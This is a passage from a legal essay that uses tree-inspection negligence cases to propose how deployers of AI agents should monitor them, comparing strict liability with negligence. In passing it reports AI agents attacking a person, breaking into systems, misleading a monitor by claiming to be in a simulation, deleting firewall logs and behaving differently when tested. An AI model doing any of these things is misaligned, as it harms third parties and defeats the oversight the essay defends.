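This approach could discourage people from checking what their agents write, because reviewing a post makes them more likely to count as its publisher. But Whittaker reports that several common defences will be unavailable for statements that AI generated without human review. A business that uses an agent to publish would also gain little by skipping review, since it would probably count as a publisher anyway.

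### What courts have decided

In July 2026, the taskforce wrote that negligence law "does not appear" to have been applied to AI failures in England. This is one reason the statement relies so heavily on analogy.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes how American courts have started to hear claims about general-purpose AI. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, which was still pending in California when Mandagere wrote about it in July, a family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a young man's suicide and discouraged him from telling his parents about his thoughts. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times. In 2025, a federal court in Florida gave an early ruling in a similar case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In both cases, the person who died was using the chatbot, so neither directly concerns a duty to third parties.

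A small Canadian case is closer to the position of an ordinary deployer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable after its website's chatbot misinformed a customer about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. But Moffatt was a customer who had relied on the chatbot's answer, and the tribunal did not have to decide how often a company must check an agent that could injure a stranger.

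### The case for strict liability

An AI agent has no intentions in the ordinary sense, so legal rules that depend on intent are hard to apply to it. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) argue that courts should judge AI by objective standards and hold the people and companies that use it responsible for reducing its risks. Such standards include negligence, which asks what a reasonable person would have done, and strict liability.

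Strict liability would spare courts from having to decide how much care was enough. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Position Paper* (2022), from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, argues that this is hard to determine in a fast-moving field and that judges probably know less about the field than developers do. Judges do decide difficult technical disputes with the help of experts, including disputes over fungi and tree roots, but as the A45 case showed, the outcome can then depend heavily on which expert the judge believes.

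Negligence also requires the injured person to identify a precaution that the defendant should have taken. An essay in the magazine Noema gives the example of a criminal who gets around a model's safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. The developer would probably not be liable if it had done all the standard testing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. This conclusion may be too pessimistic, since courts can find a whole industry's practice inadequate. But the victim would still have to show that a better precaution was available and would have worked.

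Some harm goes uncompensated even when a deployer monitors its agent perfectly. Where nobody was at fault, the taskforce accepts that "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so the injured person bears the loss. This seems especially hard on someone like the guest, who gained nothing from the agent.

Strict liability also affects whether a company uses an agent at all. Suppose an agent saves a company £40,000 a year but causes an expected £60,000 of harm to strangers. Monitoring costs £5,000 a year and reduces the expected harm to £45,000. Under Hand's formula, the company must monitor the agent, because monitoring prevents £15,000 of harm. If it does, it is not negligent, so it owes nothing for the remaining £45,000 of harm and gains £35,000 a year. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for that harm and would lose £10,000 a year, so it would either switch the agent off or find a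 safer one.

Finally, strict liability would remove the question on which the claims in *Micklewright* and *Ivancic* failed. The guest would not have to prove that a reasonable inspection would have found the agent's false entry in time, but would still have to prove that the entry left the boiler unrepaired.

The law professor Gabriel Weil is a leading supporter of strict liability for advanced AI. Weil's forthcoming *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which Ramakrishnan cites, combines strict liability with punitive damages (payments on top of the victim's actual loss). According to Abungu, Weil thinks that if courts keep to negligence, they should still hold developers liable when the general risk was foreseeable, even if the specific harm was not.

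Existing strict liability rules would seldom apply to an ordinary deployer. American law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which *Insuring emerging risks* describes as unusual activities that remain highly risky even when people take reasonable care. An agent that answers tenants' emails is hardly unusual, and agents become less unusual as more companies adopt them. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products but probably does not cover pure software, which the EU's new Product Liability Directive does cover. The Law Commission is reviewing the British Act.

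### The case for keeping negligence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for developing and releasing general-purpose models. These models can write software, advise patients or act as agents, and negligence is flexible enough to cover all these uses. It also takes more account of benefits to people other than the developer.

Suppose the £40,000 agent also saves tenants £20,000 worth of time each year, for which the company cannot charge them. Counting everyone, the agent does £10,000 more good than harm a year. But the company would still lose £10,000 under strict liability and switch the agent off, whereas under negligence it would monitor the agent and keep using it.

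This argument is strongest for a developer whose model benefits millions of people in ways it can't charge for. It is weaker for a property manager, which keeps much of what its agent saves and can raise its fees if tenants value the service. Whether strict liability would discourage too many useful agents therefore depends on who has to pay. A small company might be unable to pay for a serious injury. Unless it had to carry insurance, strict liability would then neither compensate the victim fully nor give the company enough reason to be careful.

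Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also thinks existing law should be adjusted rather than replaced. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical cases, where nobody can be sure whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment. Herbosch sees AI as largely similar to traditional products, with special difficulties mainly where a system is very complex or many of its benefits go to others. But Herbosch distinguishes a driver who chooses an autonomous car from a hospital patient who doesn't know AI is involved. The patient has no control over the risk, and neither does a stranger whom an agent harms.

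Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove in some cases. If a model's behaviour closely resembled a human crime or intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan would also let people claim for economic or emotional harm when a model's behaviour closely resembled serious human wrongdoing. Both changes could have helped the companies whose systems Claude broke into, since their losses may have been purely financial and Anthropic held nearly all the evidence. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful, so the proposal is a compromise between ordinary negligence and strict liability.

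Liability for negligence can discourage a deployer from looking for faults, much as the American notice rule can discourage tree owners from inspecting their trees. Under strict liability, the deployer has to pay for the harm in any case, so finding a fault early can only reduce what it owes. It may still prefer not to keep or share detailed logs, because they could prove that its agent caused the harm.

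Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is serious for the most advanced AI. Its developers are best placed to discover its risks, but the threat of being sued gives them a reason not to investigate or disclose what they find. No change to liability rules would fully solve this, so Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to check, before anyone is hurt, that developers are investigating the risks properly.

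## The tree rules applied to AI agents

The tree cases and the AI incidents went wrong in similar ways. At Witley, nobody looked where a fungal bracket was growing, and at Anthropic, nobody read the log of the January break-in for at least six months. On the A45, the surveyor stayed in a car and could not properly see the trunk from it. One of Anthropic's monitors relied on what the model wrote, which included a claim that the model was in a simulation. Newcastle's staff lost a warning about a willow, and OpenAI launched GPT-4o despite a warning about it.

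Tree owners and deployers both have too much to inspect. A council cannot pay an expert to examine every tree, and a company with a busy agent cannot pay people to read everything it does. For trees, English courts have accepted staged inspection as the solution. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government body IMDA, takes a similar view of agents. It considers continuous human oversight of every task "impractical at scale", and recommends that people approve the most important actions while automated monitoring covers the rest.

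### A proposed standard

The following standard is a proposal based on the tree cases. No court or legislature has adopted it.

1. Sort agents by the harm they could do to third parties.
2. Check all of them cheaply and regularly.
3. Examine an agent closely after a trigger, such as a model update, a new permission, a complaint or an unusual log entry.
4. Use reviewers who can recognise the problem.
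5. Record each concern, give it to a named person and make sure that person deals with it.
6. Restrict or stop the agent while a known defect remains dangerous.

The tree cases support some of these steps better than others.

| Step | Closest cases | Strength of the support |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by harm | *Witley* | Strong. The lime's size, age, weight and position justified more frequent inspection |
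| Check regularly | *Caminer*, *Hind* | Strong in England, weaker in American states that require notice |
| Examine after a trigger | *Hind*, *Micklewright* | Strong |
| Use competent reviewers | *Caminer*, *Colar* | Fairly strong, though *Colar* is only a county court decision |
| Complete the follow-up | The Newcastle prosecution | Weak as authority on negligence, because the council pleaded guilty to a crime |
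| Restrict or stop | *Noble*, *Quinn* | Partial. Owners must deal with a known danger, but neither case decided what they must do in the meantime |

**Sorting.** The harm an agent could do depends more on its permissions than on how clever its model is. An agent that drafts letters for a person to send is fairly safe, but the same model could kill someone if it can mark boiler checks as complete. IMDA recommends considering what an agent can do, whether its actions can be reversed, and how freely it acts. It cites the drug company MSD, which sorts agents into five levels. Agents at the lowest levels get a light review, and those in the middle get an impact assessment. For the highest levels, MSD is building software that enforces its rules while the agent runs. These levels mainly measure an agent's freedom, so a deployer also needs to ask whom the agent could hurt, because even an agent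 with a narrow clerical job, such as recording boiler checks, could make a fatal mistake.

**Regular checks.** A deployer could set the inspection interval by putting an expiry date on each agent's permission to operate. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes a filed record that states how long an agent may run, how closely the deployer will monitor it, and what will replace it if it has to stop. Running the agent past that date, or after an alarm, would breach the deployer's duty. The paper compares this to an aircraft's airworthiness certificate, which remains effective only while the owner keeps up the required maintenance.

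If a regulation required such a record, American courts could apply negligence per se, the rule that breaking certain safety laws is itself negligent, and would not need to debate what was reasonable. At Witley, the 2006 survey had a stated life of 24 months, but the council waited three years. Under an expiry rule, that delay alone would have proved a breach. However, a deployer that chooses its own expiry date will be tempted to choose a distant one, so a regulator or insurer would need the power to reject it.

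**Triggers.** IMDA suggests deciding in advance which changes call for a review and how thorough it should be. Small changes to an agent's instructions might get a light review, while a new model or more autonomy might get a full one. This seems sensible, but even a minor edit should get a quick test, because small changes to instructions can matter. A few lines telling the agent MJ Rathbun to stand firm may have contributed to its attack on Scott Shambaugh.

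**Reviewers.** Someone who reviews boiler records needs to know what a genuine safety check looks like more than they need to know how the model works. They also have to stay alert. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. The robot had already malfunctioned, but every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe route.

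IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they decide. Few rejections may mean that reviewers are approving everything or that the agent is good. A deployer could find out which by planting false entries in the queue. If a reviewer caught eight of 20, the deployer would know that the reviewer was missing more than half.

**Follow-up.** Reviewers need logs that the agent cannot alter. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a hypothetical example in which an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. A secure log alone would not have been enough at Newcastle, where the council also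 needed a deadline and a person responsible for meeting it.

**Restricting or stopping.** The cyber agencies recommend rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and a way to restore a version known to work. IMDA proposes leaving minor alerts for a scheduled review but halting the agent after a serious one until a person has reviewed it. These measures resemble fencing off the ground under a suspect tree. The property manager could stop its agent from closing safety jobs but let it keep answering emails. Someone must be ready to take over, because halting the agent might otherwise leave a tenant without heating.

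*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a different standard, which would judge developers by whether they built in specific features, such as points where the agent must ask for confirmation and logs that can show "when delegation became drift". A court could check for such features more easily than it could decide what was reasonable. The features would also help deployers, but somebody would still have to read the logs. Under the proposal, a user's informed waiver of these safeguards could weaken that user's own claim. It should not weaken a third party's claim, because the third party did not agree to the waiver.

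### A small firm and a large one

A property manager with one AI agent could do most of the regular checking in about an hour a week. Suppose the agent closes 500 jobs a week, 25 of which concern gas, electricity or fire safety. An employee who knows the work could compare those 25 with contractors' invoices in 50 minutes, at two minutes each, and then glance at a few of the others. It might take even less time to stop the agent from closing safety jobs and have an employee confirm the five that come up each working day.

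Before switching to a new model, the manager could run it on 50 old jobs, including some where no contractor had visited. This would catch a fault that appeared in one job in ten, but probably not one that appeared in one job in 1,000. The firm would not normally need an AI engineer, just as Kathleen Hind did not need an arboriculturist. It would need outside help if its employees saw something they could not explain or if none of them understood the records.

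If the firm leaves monitoring to the company that supplied the agent, it should, after *Hind* and *Colar*, explicitly ask for safety monitoring and check that the supplier is doing it.

Suppose a national landlord uses the same kind of agent for a million sessions a month, where a session is one task from start to finish. The landlord should run automated checks on every session, use trained reviewers, keep a central list of unresolved concerns and have someone on call at night who can stop the agent. It should also decide who watches for changes to the model. IMDA reports that PwC Singapore gives this job to its central AI team instead of leaving it to the staff who use its report-writing agent.

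The tree cases suggest that the landlord would have to make more formal and skilled regular checks than the small firm, and that having a million sessions would not excuse it from making them. But like the National Trust at Lyme Park, it would need an expert examination only where there was a reason for one.

### What Hand's formula requires

Suppose that one in 100,000 of the landlord's sessions causes a $20,000 loss to a third party. A million sessions would cause ten such losses a month, so the expected loss is

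10 × $20,000 = $200,000 a month

In this example, with invented figures throughout, automated checks of every session cost $10,000 a month and flag 0.5% of them, or 5,000. Experts review the flagged sessions at $5 each, for a total of $25,000. Together, the checks and reviews prevent 60% of the loss. The alternative is for people to review every session, also at $5 each.

| Precaution | Monthly cost | Monthly loss prevented | Does Hand's formula require it? |
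|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks and expert review of flagged sessions | $35,000 | $120,000 | Yes |
| Human review of every session | $5 million | At most $200,000 | No |

The landlord would be careless not to use the staged checks. They would be worth their cost even if they prevented only $40,000, a fifth of the loss. Reviewing every session would cost at least 25 times as much as the harm it prevented.

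The staged checks leave $80,000 of loss a month. The people the agent harmed would bear this loss unless they could identify another precaution that would reduce it by more than the precaution cost. For example, if better automated checks cost another $15,000 and prevented 70% of the original loss instead of 60%, they would save another $20,000, so the formula would require them too.

The result also depends on how serious the harm is. If each bad session caused a $2 million injury, the staged checks would still leave $8 million in losses a month. Reviewing every session for $5 million would then be worthwhile if it prevented more than about five-eighths of that loss. But a company whose agent seriously injured several people a month should remove the agent's dangerous permission instead of hiring people to review every session.

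The 60% figure is the hardest to know in practice. The landlord could estimate it by planting errors, but only for the kinds of errors it thought to plant. The checks also have to work fast enough to prevent the harm. A reviewer who finds a wrongful payment after a week may still be able to recover the money, but a week may be too long to leave a false boiler record undetected.

### Reading a random sample of the logs

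The landlord might decide to read a random sample instead of using automated checks to choose the sessions. If a fraction q of sessions contain a harmful act and reviewers read n of them, then

chance of finding at least one harmful act = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

This assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful act they read. With q at one in 100,000, the results are as follows.

| Sessions read | Cost at $5 each | Chance of finding at least one |
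|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | $150,000 | About 26% |
| 69,000 | $345,000 | About 50% |
| 300,000 | $1.5 million | About 95% |

Reading 30,000 sessions a month would probably find none of the ten harmful sessions. Reading sessions flagged by the automated checks works much better because harmful sessions are more common among them. If six of the ten are among the 5,000 flagged sessions, reading a random half of those would cost $12,500 and find at least one harmful session about 98% of the time.

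An injured person would therefore struggle to win by arguing only that the landlord should have read more random sessions. A sample of 30,000 would probably not have revealed the fault, so the claim could fail on causation, as it did in *Micklewright*. A sample large enough to make discovery more likely than not would cost more than the expected loss, so the landlord would not have to read it under Hand's formula. The injured person would do better to argue for automated checks, or to show that the fault had lasted for months, since three monthly samples of 30,000 would have had about a 59% chance of revealing it.

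Random samples are more useful for finding common faults that the automated checks were not designed to catch. If a new fault affected one session in 1,000, reading 3,000 random sessions would cost $15,000 and have about a 95% chance of finding it. A deployer should therefore usually combine a modest random sample with reviews of flagged sessions.

### When an update causes harm within hours

The bracket at Witley was visible for about 28 months before the lime fell, whereas a bad update to an agent might hurt someone within six hours. By the formula used for the lime, a perfect inspector would miss a six-hour detection window about 99% of the time if they came every 30 days, and 75% of the time if they came daily.

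When a deployer knows that an update is coming, testing the new version before release is a better option than inspecting every six hours, though inspections would also solve the problem in theory. At a million sessions a month, a fault affecting one session in 1,000 would cause about 33 harmful sessions on the first day, or $667,000 in losses at $20,000 each. Running the new version on 3,000 old tasks would reveal the fault about 95% of the time. Reviewing the results at $5 each would cost $15,000, so Hand's formula could justify the test even if the chance that the update contained such a fault were only about one in 40.

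A test of this size would probably miss a fault affecting one session in 100,000, so the deployer should also release the update gradually. If the new version handled only 1% of sessions at first, the more common fault would cause about one harmful session every three days instead of 33 a day. This would limit the damage while reviewers looked for problems, though it would not make any session safer.

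IMDA describes how GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, released coding agents gradually. GovTech first gave them only to its own employees, limited the agents to less critical systems and did not let them connect to outside tools. It used this phase to fix problems and prepare further controls before offering the agents to other agencies.

If the supplier changes the model without telling the deployer, the deployer cannot test the new version in advance. Where the supplier reveals enough information, a cheap automated probe can check for changes every hour. If the probe detects one, the deployer could suspend the most dangerous permissions until it has tested the new version. For permissions that could let the agent kill someone within hours, a human approval step may still be safer than inspection at any interval.

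### Where agents differ from trees

**Agents are artificial, and deployers choose to use them.** That is a reason to expect more of deployers than of tree owners. American courts apply ordinary negligence rules to artificial conditions even where they excuse natural ones. The English rule that considers what an owner can afford comes from cases about hazards the owner did not create, so a deployer has a weaker claim to that leniency. A deployer that cannot afford to monitor a dangerous agent can usually choose not to use one. But choosing to use an agent does not by itself make a deployer strictly liable, just as people who choose to drive are generally liable for accidents only if they were careless.

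Logs make an AI agent easier to inspect than a tree, because the agent can record every step it takes. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though most tug companies did not supply radios. *Operational Agency* (2026) compares safety logs and risk assessments to those radios, and argues that the availability of safety logs likewise creates a duty to act on them.

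The comparison is persuasive for a clear alert, but less so for millions of lines of ordinary log entries. A captain who hears a radio warning knows that a storm is coming, whereas the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution that agents' logs can be enormous, repetitive and hard to interpret. The relevant burden is therefore the work of finding a warning in the log. Automated checks reduce that work, so failing to use them is harder to excuse than failing to read everything.

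**Copies share faults.** Testing one copy of an agent provides evidence about every copy with the same model, instructions and permissions, whereas finding one oak healthy reveals little about the next. This makes inspecting agents more efficient. But the copies also share any fault the test misses, as Waymo's cars did, so a deployer should avoid updating every copy on the same day and should check all of them after an incident involving one. Copies with different memories or permissions may still need separate tests.

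**Unlike a tree, an agent may behave differently when it is inspected.** The cyber agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during a test, so 3,000 successful tests would be much weaker evidence if the agent could tell that they were tests. A deployer should therefore also check the agent's real work, using records the agent does not control. For example, if the agent logs a boiler visit, the deployer can check whether a contractor sent an invoice for it. If an agent does noticeably better in tests than in real use, that difference alone should trigger a closer examination.

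**Deployers can inspect an agent without seeing inside the supplier's model.** Hind could not see inside her ash tree either, and courts asked what she could learn from the outside. A deployer can look at what its agent did, test it with known tasks and compare its records with other evidence. It can also question the supplier. IMDA recommends asking suppliers to disclose what their agents can do and how they handle data, and to provide logs of the tools the agents use. If a supplier refuses, IMDA suggests finding another or giving the agent less to do. A small firm may have no bargaining power over a large AI company, but it can still deny the agent access to safety records.

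### No settled inspecting profession

Tree owners can hire arboriculturists, whose methods have developed over decades, but deployers have no comparable profession. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, the American government's standards institute, drew on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It found that best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI after release were still "nascent". Workshop participants described a lack of trusted standards, high costs and difficulty in hiring qualified people.

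Participants also left open who should do the monitoring and whether its timing should depend on events, fixed intervals or both. One asked whether "continuous" really means continuous.

This uncertainty could help a deployer, which could rely on Lord Reid's reasoning in *Caminer* to argue that it was reasonable not to use a method that hardly anyone else used. But *The T.J. Hooper* shows that a court can find an industry's usual practice inadequate, especially when a precaution is cheap and available.

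A deployer would also find it harder to use the Bolam test, which depends on a responsible body of fellow professionals. If no such body exists, a court would probably apply the ordinary negligence test and choose between the parties' experts, as in the A45 case.

### Guidance a court could use

For AI agents, the two guides from May 2026 are the closest equivalents to the documents the judges used at Witley. Neither is binding in an English negligence case. A&O Shearman report that the UK taskforce expects standards of care to depend heavily on the facts, so no guide is likely to settle a case alone. But either could show what a careful deployer might have known and done.

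The cyber agencies wrote their guide partly for organisations that operate agents. That gives it an advantage over the HSE guidance that the judge at Witley discounted, which the HSE wrote for its own inspectors. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also helped write the guide, so an English court may give it more weight than guidance written only for Singapore. However, the guide is mainly about security, so a court might find it more useful on attacks and permissions than on ordinary mistakes.

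IMDA's framework covers everyday operation in more detail, including reviewers, alerts and changes to the model. IMDA revised it using feedback from more than 60 companies, so it is some evidence of what industry considers practical. But companies benefit from guidance that is cheap to follow, and many of the framework's examples come from companies describing their own systems.

The two guides disagree about which tasks agents should do. The cyber agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A tenant's guest poisoned by a faulty boiler could cite that advice against a property manager whose agent updated safety records. The manager could reply that IMDA accepts agents in more sensitive work if the deployer controls them properly, and gives examples involving recruitment and payroll. A judge would have to choose between the guides, as the judges at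 Witley chose between the HSE and the Forestry Commission. For the boiler agent, the cyber agencies' caution seems more persuasive, because a person could confirm the few safety jobs at little cost.

Neither guide sets a general inspection interval. IMDA recommends regular audits and the cyber agencies recommend continuous monitoring, but a deployer still has to decide what a person should inspect and how often. A court would also have to check what guidance existed at the time. In February, the operator of MJ Rathbun could have read the first version of IMDA's framework, released in January, but not the May revision or the cyber agencies' guide.

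Htin would give recognised standards more legal weight by treating compliance with any widely accepted standard as initial evidence of reasonable care, which an injured person could then try to rebut. Htin cites a Texas law that protects developers who comply with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or another nationally recognised framework. Htin's proposal would give companies more certainty and a reason to adopt good practices before anyone gets hurt.

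*Witley* shows why the protection should have limits. General guidelines did not excuse the council for disregarding stricter advice about one tree. A property manager that followed every recommendation in IMDA's framework but ignored a contractor's letter about missed boiler visits would make much the same mistake.
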